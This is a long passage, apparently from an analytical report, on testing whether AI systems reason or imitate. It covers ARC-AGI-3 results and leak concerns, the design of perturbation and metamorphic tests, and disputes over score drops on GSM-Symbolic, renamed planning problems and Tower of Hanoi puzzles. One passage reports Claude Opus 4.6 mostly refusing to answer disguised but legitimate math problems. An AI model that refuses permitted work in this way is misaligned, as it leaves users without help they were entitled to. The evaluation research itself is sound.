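The early failures show why completing a level is weak evidence of understanding it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games together with the models' reasoning. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, because the level was forgiving enough for that theory to work. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept to the same theory and never recovered. Giving later levels more weight reduces the credit for accidental successes like this.

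Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. They often noticed what an action did, such as rotating an object, without working out how this helped to reach the goal. The benchmark is meant to detect such failures to learn a new game.

Doing well on ARC-AGI-2 did not guarantee doing well on the games. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The model may have practiced heavily on grid puzzles, or it may reason well about a fixed puzzle but explore badly.

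GPT-6 Astra, the first model to come close to 100%, also needed fewer actions than people to learn the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. Because of the 115% limit, the score shows little of Astra's lead, so the action counts are more informative.

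Astra cost much more per game than the human testers did. Its best run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore learns as efficiently as a person when measured by the number of actions it takes, but not by cost.

### Whether preparation could explain the scores

A very low action count is ambiguous, because an agent that already knew the game would also need few actions. The foundation distinguishes the fewest actions needed by someone who knows the rules from the fewest anyone used when playing the game for the first time. The difference is roughly the number of actions needed to explore. If an agent played the shortest solution to a private game's first level before anything on the screen could have revealed the goal, it would probably have seen the game before. Testers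 could search the recordings for such cases. The notes and programs that Astra wrote while working out the rules are evidence against prior knowledge, at least for the games in which it wrote them.

The semi-private games could have leaked, since every official test sends them through a company's servers. By the time GPT-6.2 scored 100%, the foundation had already published scores for at least five earlier OpenAI models. The foundation considers the risk small. A leak also would not easily explain why companies with separate servers all reached 97% or more within about ten weeks. Training on similar games could explain that better, because every company could see the same 25 public examples.

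The foundation's annual competition provides a check on leaks because its final ranking uses the fully private games and the agents run without internet access. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won in December 2026 with a score of 72.56%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers a $700,000 grand prize for a score of 100%, and no one has claimed it. Tufa Labs' result shows that a system can score high without leaked games. Its score is lower than the commercial models' scores, but the competition limits hardware and running time, so the gap does not show that those models had seen their games before.

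However, the competition's agents are prepared for this type of game, and the official leaderboard tries to exclude such preparation. For example, Frieder's agent, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files to reread later. Nobody trained its weights on the test games, but Frieder designed this routine for ARC-AGI-3, and one of the selected submissions used weights from additional reinforcement learning.

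Each contest therefore leaves open the possibility of leaks, preparation or both. The competition gives good evidence that current systems can work out the rules of games they have not seen. The commercial models' results suggest that systems can do this without a routine designed for the benchmark, but the strength of that evidence depends on training data that the developers have not disclosed. Testers could learn more by running a model released before ARC-AGI-3's preview with the same harness as Astra. If the older model still failed, the harness alone could not explain Astra's success, though special training still might.

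### The foundation's interpretation

ARC Prize describes Astra's result as "meaningful progress towards generalization" and does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC-AGI-3 tests a narrow range of those skills, since its games have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance events. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which no model has yet done.

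In April, when models were scoring below 1%, the foundation wrote of its human data, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It now does not accept a perfect score as proof of AGI. The two positions are consistent if passing the test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. The April claim is still open to objection, because the low scores partly reflected the harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes a large gain for GPT-5.6 to two changes in how OpenAI's software handled memory.

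The foundation's interpretation also seems about right for general reasoning. Script-writers had far less to work with than in ARC-AGI-2, and the models succeeded on games with new rules. A network that could only reproduce the solutions to the public games would have failed most of the private ones. The remaining doubt is whether developers had covered this kind of game so thoroughly in training that the models had little left to work out.

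According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. The most informative scores may come from models released before anyone outside the foundation has seen the format, because their developers could not have prepared for it. The foundation published three ARC-AGI-3 games eight months before launch, which gave developers time to prepare. It could prevent this for ARC-AGI-4 by testing GPT-6.2 and its rivals on the new tasks before releasing any examples.

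## Designing perturbation tests

A perturbation test modifies problems that the system already solves, so it costs much less than commissioning 135 new games and paying people to play them, which few testers can afford. The meaning of a pass depends on the change, and with some changes a system can pass without reading the problem at all.

### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

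A tester might start with a short problem: "A van drives 120 km at 60 km/h. How long does the trip take?" The answer is 2 hours. Changes such as renaming the van, reordering the facts or adding an irrelevant one should not change the answer. Changes such as a new distance or a new rule should change it in a way the tester can work out beforehand.

The table shows how two very simple systems perform. One always answers "2 hours". The other is a script that finds the distance and speed in the text and divides the distance by the speed.

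| Change | Correct answer | Always "2 hours" | Distance ÷ speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van becomes a lorry | 2 hours | Right | Right |
| The speed comes before the distance | 2 hours | Right | Right |
| The van is carrying 40 boxes | 2 hours | Right | Right |
| The distance is 180 km | 3 hours | Wrong | Right |
| The driver takes a 30-minute break | 2.5 hours | Wrong | Wrong |

A program that always gives the original answer passes every test in which the change shouldn't affect the answer. Such tests can expose a system that depends on particular wording, but they can't show that a system uses the facts in the problem. The script also handles the new distance, because distance is one of its parameters. Only the break is something its programmer didn't provide for, and a programmer who had thought of breaks could have added a parameter for them too.

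A tester can also reverse a rule. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes problems that redefine the order of operations so that addition comes before multiplication. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20, and a system that answers 14 probably used the usual order.

It helps if a copied answer would be wrong in a recognisable way, as 14 is here. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took 25 well-known logic puzzles and wrote 149 variants that resemble the originals but have different answers. If a model gives the famous answer to a variant, it has probably recalled the original puzzle.

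### How well fixed code copes

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *CPU-ARC* that a script can handle both kinds of change. They had Claude Opus 4.5 solve a problem once and then turn its solution into a Python program. When a similar question arrives, a small language model extracts the values and the program calculates the answer, occasionally querying the small model about a detail such as a unit of temperature.

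One example is to count the divisors of 196. The solution factorises the number into primes, adds one to each exponent and multiplies the results. Since 196 = 2² × 7², it has 3 × 3 = 9 divisors. A program that follows these steps can also find that 144 has 15 divisors.

Belcak and colleagues tested such programs on eight sets of problems, mostly in mathematics and science. Programs that had solved the original problem solved 94–98% of versions with new wording, 91–99% with new values and 91–96% with both. A model that scores 95% on perturbed items of this kind therefore does about as well as fixed code that uses a small language model to read the question.

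The programs did so well partly because Belcak and colleagues allowed only new values for which the original reasoning still worked. Many perturbation tests have the same restriction. A tester could go beyond it by asking how many *odd* divisors 196 has. The answer is 3, but a program that counts all divisors would still return 9.

### Checking answers without an answer key

Software testers developed a way to use related questions when nobody knows the right answer to any of them. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. If the network is large, a tester can't easily confirm the distance that the program reports, but she does know how certain distances must fit together:

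- If every road is two-way, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.
- If the shortest route from A to B passes through C, the distances from A to C and from C to B add up to the total.

If the program's answers break either rule, the program has a bug. Each rule is a metamorphic relation, which specifies how the outputs must be related when two or more inputs are related in a certain way.

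These relations can expose errors but can't show that an answer is right. A program that always reports 5 km satisfies the first relation and breaks the second, since 5 + 5 is not 5, but a program that always reports 0 km satisfies both. Relations also hold only under certain conditions. The first doesn't hold for one-way streets, or for a version of the key-and-door game in which doors lock behind the player.

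*Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to language. It distinguishes invariance tests, in which the output should stay the same, from directional expectation tests, in which it should change in a certain way. One invariance test changes "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline and checks that a program's sentiment rating stays the same. One directional expectation test adds "You are lame." to a tweet and checks that the rating does not become more positive.

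A program that gives every tweet the same rating passes both of these tests, because the directional test penalises only a change in the wrong direction. To catch such a program, a test has to require the output to change. Another of their tests does this by taking two questions about the population of England that mean the same thing and changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of them. To pass, a program that labelled the original pair as duplicates must label the new pair as non-duplicates.

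The same problem arises in logic. *LGMT* (2026) replaces "if P, then Q" with the equivalent "if not Q, then not P", which should never change a model's verdict on an argument. A model that calls every argument valid would pass this test, so the tester also needs changes that make a valid argument invalid.

Metamorphic relations are useful mainly because one relation can generate any number of tests. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes how Terragni's group collected 191 relations for language tasks, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two other older models. On average, 18% of the tests showed a violation. But when the group checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real failures. In other cases, a paraphrase had changed the meaning, or the model had given two different but acceptable answers. If those 937 were typical, the true failure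 rate was nearer 11%.

### How many changes a test needs

Khanbayov and colleagues prove how many perturbations it takes to establish which inputs a system uses. Their theorem covers systems that receive *n* positive numbers *v₁*, …, *vₙ* and return a positive number of the form

answer = *κ* × *v₁*^*θ₁* × … × *vₙ*^*θₙ*

Such a system is called log-linear. The exponent *θᵢ* measures how strongly the answer depends on input *i*, and an exponent of 0 means that the system ignores that input. Travel time is distance divided by speed, so its exponents are 1 for distance and −1 for speed. The proof goes as follows:

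1. The tester multiplies each input *vᵢ* by a factor *aᵢ* of her choice and records the response *r*, which is the new answer divided by the old one.
2. The constant *κ* and the original inputs cancel, which leaves *r* = *a₁*^*θ₁* × … × *aₙ*^*θₙ*.
3. Taking logarithms gives log *r* = *θ₁* log *a₁* + … + *θₙ* log *aₙ*. This is one linear equation, in which the exponents are the unknowns.
4. Several perturbations give several equations, which she can write together as log **r** = *U***θ**. Each row of the matrix *U* holds the logarithms of the factors for one perturbation.
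5. Two systems with exponents **θ** and **θ′** give identical responses exactly when *U*(**θ** − **θ′**) = 0. To rule this out for every pair of different systems, *U* needs *n* independent rows, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. The tester therefore needs at least *n* perturbations, and *n* independent ones are enough.

The travel problem has two inputs, so it needs two independent perturbations. The table shows how four log-linear systems respond to doubling both inputs and to doubling the distance alone.

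| System | Exponents (distance, speed) | Double both | Double distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ÷ speed | (1, −1) | × 1 | × 2 |
| Always "2 hours" | (0, 0) | × 1 | × 1 |
| Distance ÷ 60, whatever the speed | (1, 0) | × 2 | × 2 |
| Speed ÷ distance | (−1, 1) | × 1 | × ½ |

Doubling both inputs should leave the travel time unchanged, but the constant answer and the upside-down formula also pass this test. Multiplying both by 10 would be no better, because it only rescales the same row of *U*. Both of these systems fail if we double the distance alone, though the one that assumes a speed of 60 km/h still passes. Only the correct exponents pass both tests. If doubling the distance doubles the answer, *θ₁* must be 1. If doubling both inputs changes nothing, *θ₁* + *θ₂* must be 0, so *θ₂* is −1.

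A tester can check whether the system uses a particular input with one perturbation that changes only that input, so she needs *n* perturbations to establish that the system uses all *n* inputs.

A system whose answers are always twice the correct time would pass even a complete set of perturbations, because *κ* cancels, so the test should include at least one problem with a known answer. The distance ÷ speed script passes everything, including that problem. The theorem concerns which inputs affect the answer, so a tester can use it to rule out systems that ignore an input, but not to tell a reasoner from a script that has the right formula.

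### Where the theorem applies

Khanbayov and colleagues also prove that, if the answer is a reasonably well-behaved function of the inputs, log-linear systems are the only ones whose responses never depend on the starting values. Suppose a system adds half an hour to every trip for loading. At 60 km/h, doubling a distance of 120 km raises its answer from 2.5 to 4.5 hours, a factor of 1.8. Doubling a distance of 60 km raises it from 1.5 to 2.5 hours, a factor of about 1.67. Testers can detect systems that are not log-linear by repeating each perturbation from several starting values. If the responses differ by more than noise would explain, no single set of exponents describes the system.

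For discrete reasoning, the theorem is only an analogy, because features such as the colour of a key have no logarithm. It still makes sense to change the colour of the keys and the size of the grid separately, since a system might respond correctly to a combined change while ignoring one of them. But the number *n* does not apply here. If a level has three features with two possible values each, there are eight combinations. Changing one feature at a time from a single starting level covers only four of them, and a network could do anything on the other four.

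The droplet experiment, described earlier for its blind bound, shows how a real model can fall outside the theorem. The researchers asked vision-language models for the droplet's speed, which depends on how far it moves in the picture, the distance each ruler tick represents and the frame rate. They used three independent perturbations: relabelling the ruler, resizing the whole picture and stating a different frame rate. Resizing should leave the speed unchanged, much as doubling both inputs does in the travel problem.

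Only one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, took all three tests. When the researchers doubled the ruler's scale, the model's reported speed should have doubled, but on average it was 0.81 times the original. When they halved the scale, the reported speed was 0.79 times the original instead of 0.5. These results imply exponents of −0.31 and 0.33, so no single exponent fits. The researchers therefore could not recover the model's exponents even with a complete set of perturbations, but they could still conclude that it was not using the ruler correctly.

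In a further test, three models received the scale as text. None showed the correct pattern of responses, so difficulty in reading the ruler cannot be the whole explanation. All this evidence comes from 27 clips filmed with one set-up.

### Building the items

Before relying on a perturbed item, a tester should be able to answer five questions:

1. Is it as hard as the original?
2. Can it still be solved, and does it have only one correct answer?
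3. How well do people do on it?
4. Does the script solve it?
5. What response does she expect, and did she write it down before testing the system?

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) sets unusually strict rules for changes that should not affect the answer. It disguises the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order, alternating the words of two problems or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. A disguise may not add constraints, remove premises or introduce ambiguity. A Python script must be able to restore the original problem, and a person with pen and paper must be able to decode it exactly. In nearly every case, the model also receives the decoding rule in plain English, so it doesn't have to work out how the text was changed.

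The reversibility rule is useful because a program can check it for every item. Text can lose information in unexpected ways. For example, reversing a mathematical expression can create the code for a backspace, which deletes the character before it. Golikov and colleagues edited the problems to prevent this and made the same edits to the undisguised versions to keep the comparison fair.

A reversible change can still make a problem harder. Decoding a zigzag takes work and can introduce mistakes, even though the mathematics is the same. A tester can measure this extra difficulty by asking some models and some people only to write out the original text. The pen-and-paper rule is meant to keep decoding easy, but Golikov and colleagues do not report testing it on people.

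New quantities can also change the difficulty, since dividing 137 by 58 is harder than dividing 120 by 60. One solution is to make the changed problem easier than the original, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to do. If a system then fails, added difficulty is probably not the reason.

### Checking that items are valid

Changing a problem can make it impossible to solve. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models on a river-crossing puzzle in which pairs of characters cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be together. The researchers increased the number of pairs but kept the boat's capacity at three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that, at that capacity, the puzzle has no solution with more than five pairs. In reply, the original researchers restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs and noted that most models had already failed with three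 pairs. Their main finding for this puzzle therefore did not depend on the impossible items, but a search program could have found those items before the models were tested.

A changed problem may also have several correct answers. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues revised their wording whenever a model gave a logically valid answer they had not intended. It is safer to find such answers using people or models outside the test, because otherwise the wording may become fitted to the systems being compared.

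Researchers often use language models to judge large sets of items. Belcak and colleagues accepted an item only if two judges agreed that it was valid. When they changed a problem's values, they also required the model that wrote the new problem to solve the original correctly, since its answer to the new version would otherwise be hard to trust. But the writer and both judges were Claude Opus 4.5, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

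*Brittlebench* (2026) adds human checks for high-risk changes, such as typos and deleted words. Three experts examined 35 items for each combination of benchmark and change. A sample of this size catches common problems but can miss rarer ones. Even if the experts found no flaws in 35 items, the true rate of flawed items could be as high as 8% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), which matters if the tester is looking for a drop of only a few points.

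### Controls and expected responses

Testing people can reveal that a seemingly trivial change makes a problem harder. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people simple problems about everyday events, and average accuracy was 71%. People were accurate when soup was on a stove and someone turned the stove on. When the soup was on a table, they often failed to choose the correct answer, "colder". In one group of problems, accuracy was 92% when an event would change something and 79% when a small edit meant that it would not. Other participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the mistakes.

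A tester who had tried these edits only on a model might have taken its errors as a sign that it was not reasoning.

As in other tests, the tester should try both the script and the constant answer on every item. If no script exists, the tester can make one with Belcak and colleagues' method, which cost an average of $0.85 to $1.78 per problem, depending on the problem set.

Writing down the expected response in advance stops a tester from adjusting it to fit the results, but the expected response can still be wrong. An earlier version of Khanbayov and colleagues' protocol expected the reported speed of a falling droplet to double if a model used half the original frame rate. The speed should halve, because the droplet then seems to take twice as long to fall. The protocol would have penalised a model for responding correctly.

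The researchers also assumed that the ticks on their ruler were 1 millimetre apart, but they were 1/16 of an inch apart. They noticed the error because the droplet speeds measured from the video differed from free-fall predictions by an average of 40%. After the correction, the average difference was 6.7%. They had to recalculate every score that depended on the true scale and repeat the experiments whose prompts had stated the wrong one. The results of the relabelled-ruler and resized-picture tests needed no correction, because those tests compare the model's answers with each other.

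## Interpreting a drop under perturbation

When Golikov and colleagues disguised the text of competition mathematics problems, average accuracy fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small model with publicly available weights. Claude mostly refused to answer, while Nemotron-7B tried to solve the problems and failed. Readers could not see this difference from the scores alone, and neither drop is enough to show that a model imitates instead of reasoning.

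Researchers have argued about the causes of several well-known drops like these. Their follow-up experiments suggest how a tester can narrow the causes down.

### Changed names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K into templates that replace the names and numbers with variables and add conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 tests of 100 problems each, and ran 25 language models on them. They also made a set in which each problem contains an extra fact that doesn't affect the answer. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

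| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data. GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed, so that test was not good evidence of this for GPT-4o. Some of the other reported scores look like transcription errors. For example, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B have identical scores on four of the five altered sets, although they scored 61 and 74 on the originals.

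The researchers also found it notable that scores varied between the 50 tests. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst results were more than 12 points apart, although every test needed the same reasoning. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that any model that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes will vary in this way. If a model solves each problem independently with probability *p*, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of

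√(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*))

For a model that solves 79% of problems, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, and the best and worst of 50 tests would typically be about 18 points apart. The actual standard deviation for Gemma 2 9B was 3.0, which is less than chance alone would predict, probably because some templates were consistently easy for it and others consistently hard.

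The drop from the original problems is harder to dismiss, but there were only 100 of them. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of the originals, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 80% to 93%. Its average of 82.1% on the new versions falls within that range.

Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new versions could be harder. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, but the template for it allows only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with numbers from the template, and 86.6% of the time with smaller numbers, closer to the original ones. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall. However, it comes from a single template, and the same calculation for Llama 3 8B gave a difference of only 0.8 points.

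Mirzadeh and colleagues later accepted that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so even small variations in a model's accuracy count against it. This argument is most convincing when only the names change, because the arithmetic is then identical. Even then, a drop doesn't prove that a model can't reason, since a system can reason and still be distracted by an unusual name.

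They also checked the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote out in its answers and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting all of them right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic errors would then explain about 2 of the 8 points that the model lost.

### One drop with several causes

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that lets each template have its own level of difficulty. Only 8 models performed significantly differently on the new versions than on the original problems. The new versions contained larger numbers on the whole, and once the researchers adjusted for this, 4 of the 8 differences were no longer significant. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a model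 had no drop.

The researchers then changed the worked examples in the prompt to see what would make the remaining drops go away:

- Phi-2 still had a drop when the examples used different wording, but not when they had the model write Python code for a computer to run. Its difficulty was probably arithmetic.
- Gemma 2B had a drop with reworded examples, but not when the examples began by listing the given quantities. It may have been losing track of which number belonged to what.
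- Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral-7B had a drop only with the standard GSM8K prompt, and larger numbers mattered little to them. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that these models were repeating patterns from training.
- Llama 3 8B often gave empty answers when the examples used an unfamiliar format. It may have been unable to follow the format and solve the problem at the same time.

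These are hypotheses based on behaviour, and the pattern for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral-7B needs one more check, because a drop can disappear for two reasons when the prompt stops looking like GSM8K. If the score on the original problems falls, the familiar format was probably helping the model recall them. If the score on the new versions rises, the format was probably hurting its performance on them.

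All the models in this study have fewer than 30 billion weights, and none is recent. The results are more useful as a demonstration of method than as a description of current systems.

### When an irrelevant fact might be relevant

The largest drops came from adding irrelevant facts. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Giving models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant fact generally did not help.

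The forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat this test with GPT-4o and two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new facts, meant to be irrelevant, for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then checked these facts and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. It rejected, for example, the fact that referees had later reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which could well change the number of points.

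On the full set, the drops were about as large as in the original study, but on the 117 approved problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so its smaller drop on those problems can't be due to progress since 2024. More likely, models often used the extra fact because it seemed to matter.

There are three reasons for caution. With 117 problems and a score of about 95%, the margin of error is around 4 points either way, so a small real drop could go unnoticed. A second model judging the facts passed 36% of them instead of 12%, which suggests that the line between relevant and irrelevant is unclear. The drops were still close to zero with its selection, however. Most importantly, a model may call a fact ambiguous because the fact would mislead it, so the filter could remove fair but difficult problems along with the faulty ones.

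Testing people would help resolve this. If most people also subtract the small kiwis, the problem is badly worded. If people ignore the small kiwis but a model subtracts them, the model has a weakness that the filter may have hidden.

### Renamed planning problems

In planning research, testers can use a program to check for faulty problems. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with conditions and effects. In Blocksworld, for example, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the structure of the problem but disguises the names of the actions and relations. Early language models solved almost none of the disguised problems. This suggested that they relied on familiar words such as "stack", but the disguised problems could also be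 harder for any reader.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on 360 freshly generated problems from eight domains, including Blocksworld. They wrote the problems in PDDL, a formal language for planning, then made a second version of each in which random strings replaced every name. A separate program checked every plan. Many of the problems were large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench, a common earlier benchmark.

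The hand-written planners used for comparison included LAMA, from 2010, and Scorpion Maidu, which won a category of a 2023 planning competition. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

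LAMA is a good control because it uses names only to tell things apart. If "drive" becomes "xq7" everywhere in a problem, the action still has the same conditions and effects, so making the same replacement in any valid plan for the old problem gives a valid plan for the new one. The search problem is therefore the same except for its labels. Renaming could affect LAMA only by changing some incidental detail, such as the order in which it considers equally good actions. A tester can check for this by running LAMA on both versions.

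LAMA's unchanged score shows that renaming didn't make the problems unsolvable or harder to plan, but random strings could still make them harder to read. People would probably also make more mistakes with a truck called "k9vz". GPT-5's loss of 53 problems therefore shows that it benefits from meaningful names, but not that its planning is an imitation. The 152 problems it still solved matter at least as much, because a system that depended entirely on familiar words would, like GPT-4.1, have solved none of them.

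The results also show that two systems can nearly tie while solving different problems. GPT-5 solved 205 ordinary problems and LAMA 204, but in a domain about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, GPT-5 solved all 45 problems and LAMA only 15. In another, about coordinating planetary rovers, LAMA solved 34 and GPT-5 only 14. The differences across all eight domains add up to 99, so one system succeeded where the other failed on at least 99 of the 360 problems. Their error consistency (kappa) is therefore at most about 0.44, which means GPT-5 is not a close copy of LAMA.

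A model may also recognise a familiar problem under its new names. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. If its success depended on remembering the domains, it should have lost more problems in the four it did not identify. It lost a net 7 of 104 problems in the domains it identified and 7 of 141 in the others. This is fairly good evidence against simple recall, although the model might recognise a domain without writing its name.

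Gemini 3.1 Pro may have lost some of the 14 problems only because it ran out of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It wrote much more reasoning for the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Rerunning those problems with a higher limit would show how many it could have solved.

### Collapse on longer puzzles

Length limits were central to the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks has 2^*N* − 1 moves. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles but began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to nearly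 zero with more disks. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Even a system that uses the right method throughout would show a sharp fall if it made occasional mistakes. If every move is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is *p* raised to the number of moves. For example, a system that solves the eight-disk puzzle half the time would need to get each move right with a probability of about 99.73%.

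| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.001% |

The system in this example is equally reliable on each move at every puzzle size, but its score falls from 92% with five disks to 6% with ten. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar model of compounding errors to explain how longer solutions limit what networks can learn on the same puzzles.

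Critics of the Apple study blamed limits on output instead. The models could write up to about 64,000 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) assumes roughly five tokens per move. At that rate, the solution for eight disks takes only about 1,300 tokens, and a full list of moves no longer fits at 14 disks. The practical limit is lower, because the prompt told models to write out complete solutions even while they were exploring. The Apple researchers responded by removing puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that on the eight-disk puzzle, models typically made their first mistake around move 40, long before they ran out of space.

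Two later experiments support the researchers on this point. In the Tower of Hanoi test in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, no output reached the 30,000-token limit, so the limit was not the main cause of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to give only the next few moves at a time, continuing from where it had left off, but it still began to struggle at around eight disks.

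Asking for a few moves at a time makes each answer shorter, but the model still has to get all 255 moves right. The test can therefore distinguish length limits from the other explanations, but it can't show whether the model slipped occasionally or used a faulty method. To find out, a tester could place the disks in many positions that occur in a correct solution and ask for one move from each. A model that knows the method but occasionally slips should choose correctly nearly every time, whatever the number of disks.

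In one of two further checks, the Apple researchers set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of each next token. The model still failed at eight disks, so random choices did not cause the failure. But a model can also slip when its most probable token is wrong, and this check does not rule that out.

They also gave models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and for a puzzle about jumping checkers. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising, since following a method should be easier than finding one. The natural interpretation is that the models failed because they could not execute the steps reliably, not because they could not find the method. A script executes steps almost perfectly, so this failure reveals little about how the models would cope with an unfamiliar rule.

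Occasional slips cannot explain why most models failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of characters, because its solution takes just 11 moves. A system that got 99.73% of moves right would solve it 97% of the time. The Apple researchers suggest that models may have seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because a simple routine solves it. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. With three seats, the solver has to search for one of the few sequences that keep everyone safe. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a tester who varied only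 that number could easily misread the results.

Newer models can produce much longer solutions. In the planning experiments, GPT-5 found a valid plan with 1,729 steps for an elevator problem, more than the Tower of Hanoi needs with ten disks. The breakdown within about 100 moves was evidently not a permanent limit of language models, though one long plan in a repetitive domain does not show how reliable GPT-5 is.

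### Disguised text and refusals

Golikov and colleagues ran eight models on disguised problems from AIME, an American competition, and their tests combine several of these difficulties. GPT-5.4 lost an average of only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, but the open models did much worse. Qwen3-30B lost 47%, and the largest average loss was about 54%.

Averaging hides large differences between disguises. All the models did fairly well when the researchers redefined words or added double negatives. When the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems and Qwen3-30B scored 16%. When the same text ran up and down the columns, Gemini fell to 65% and Qwen3-30B to about 1%.

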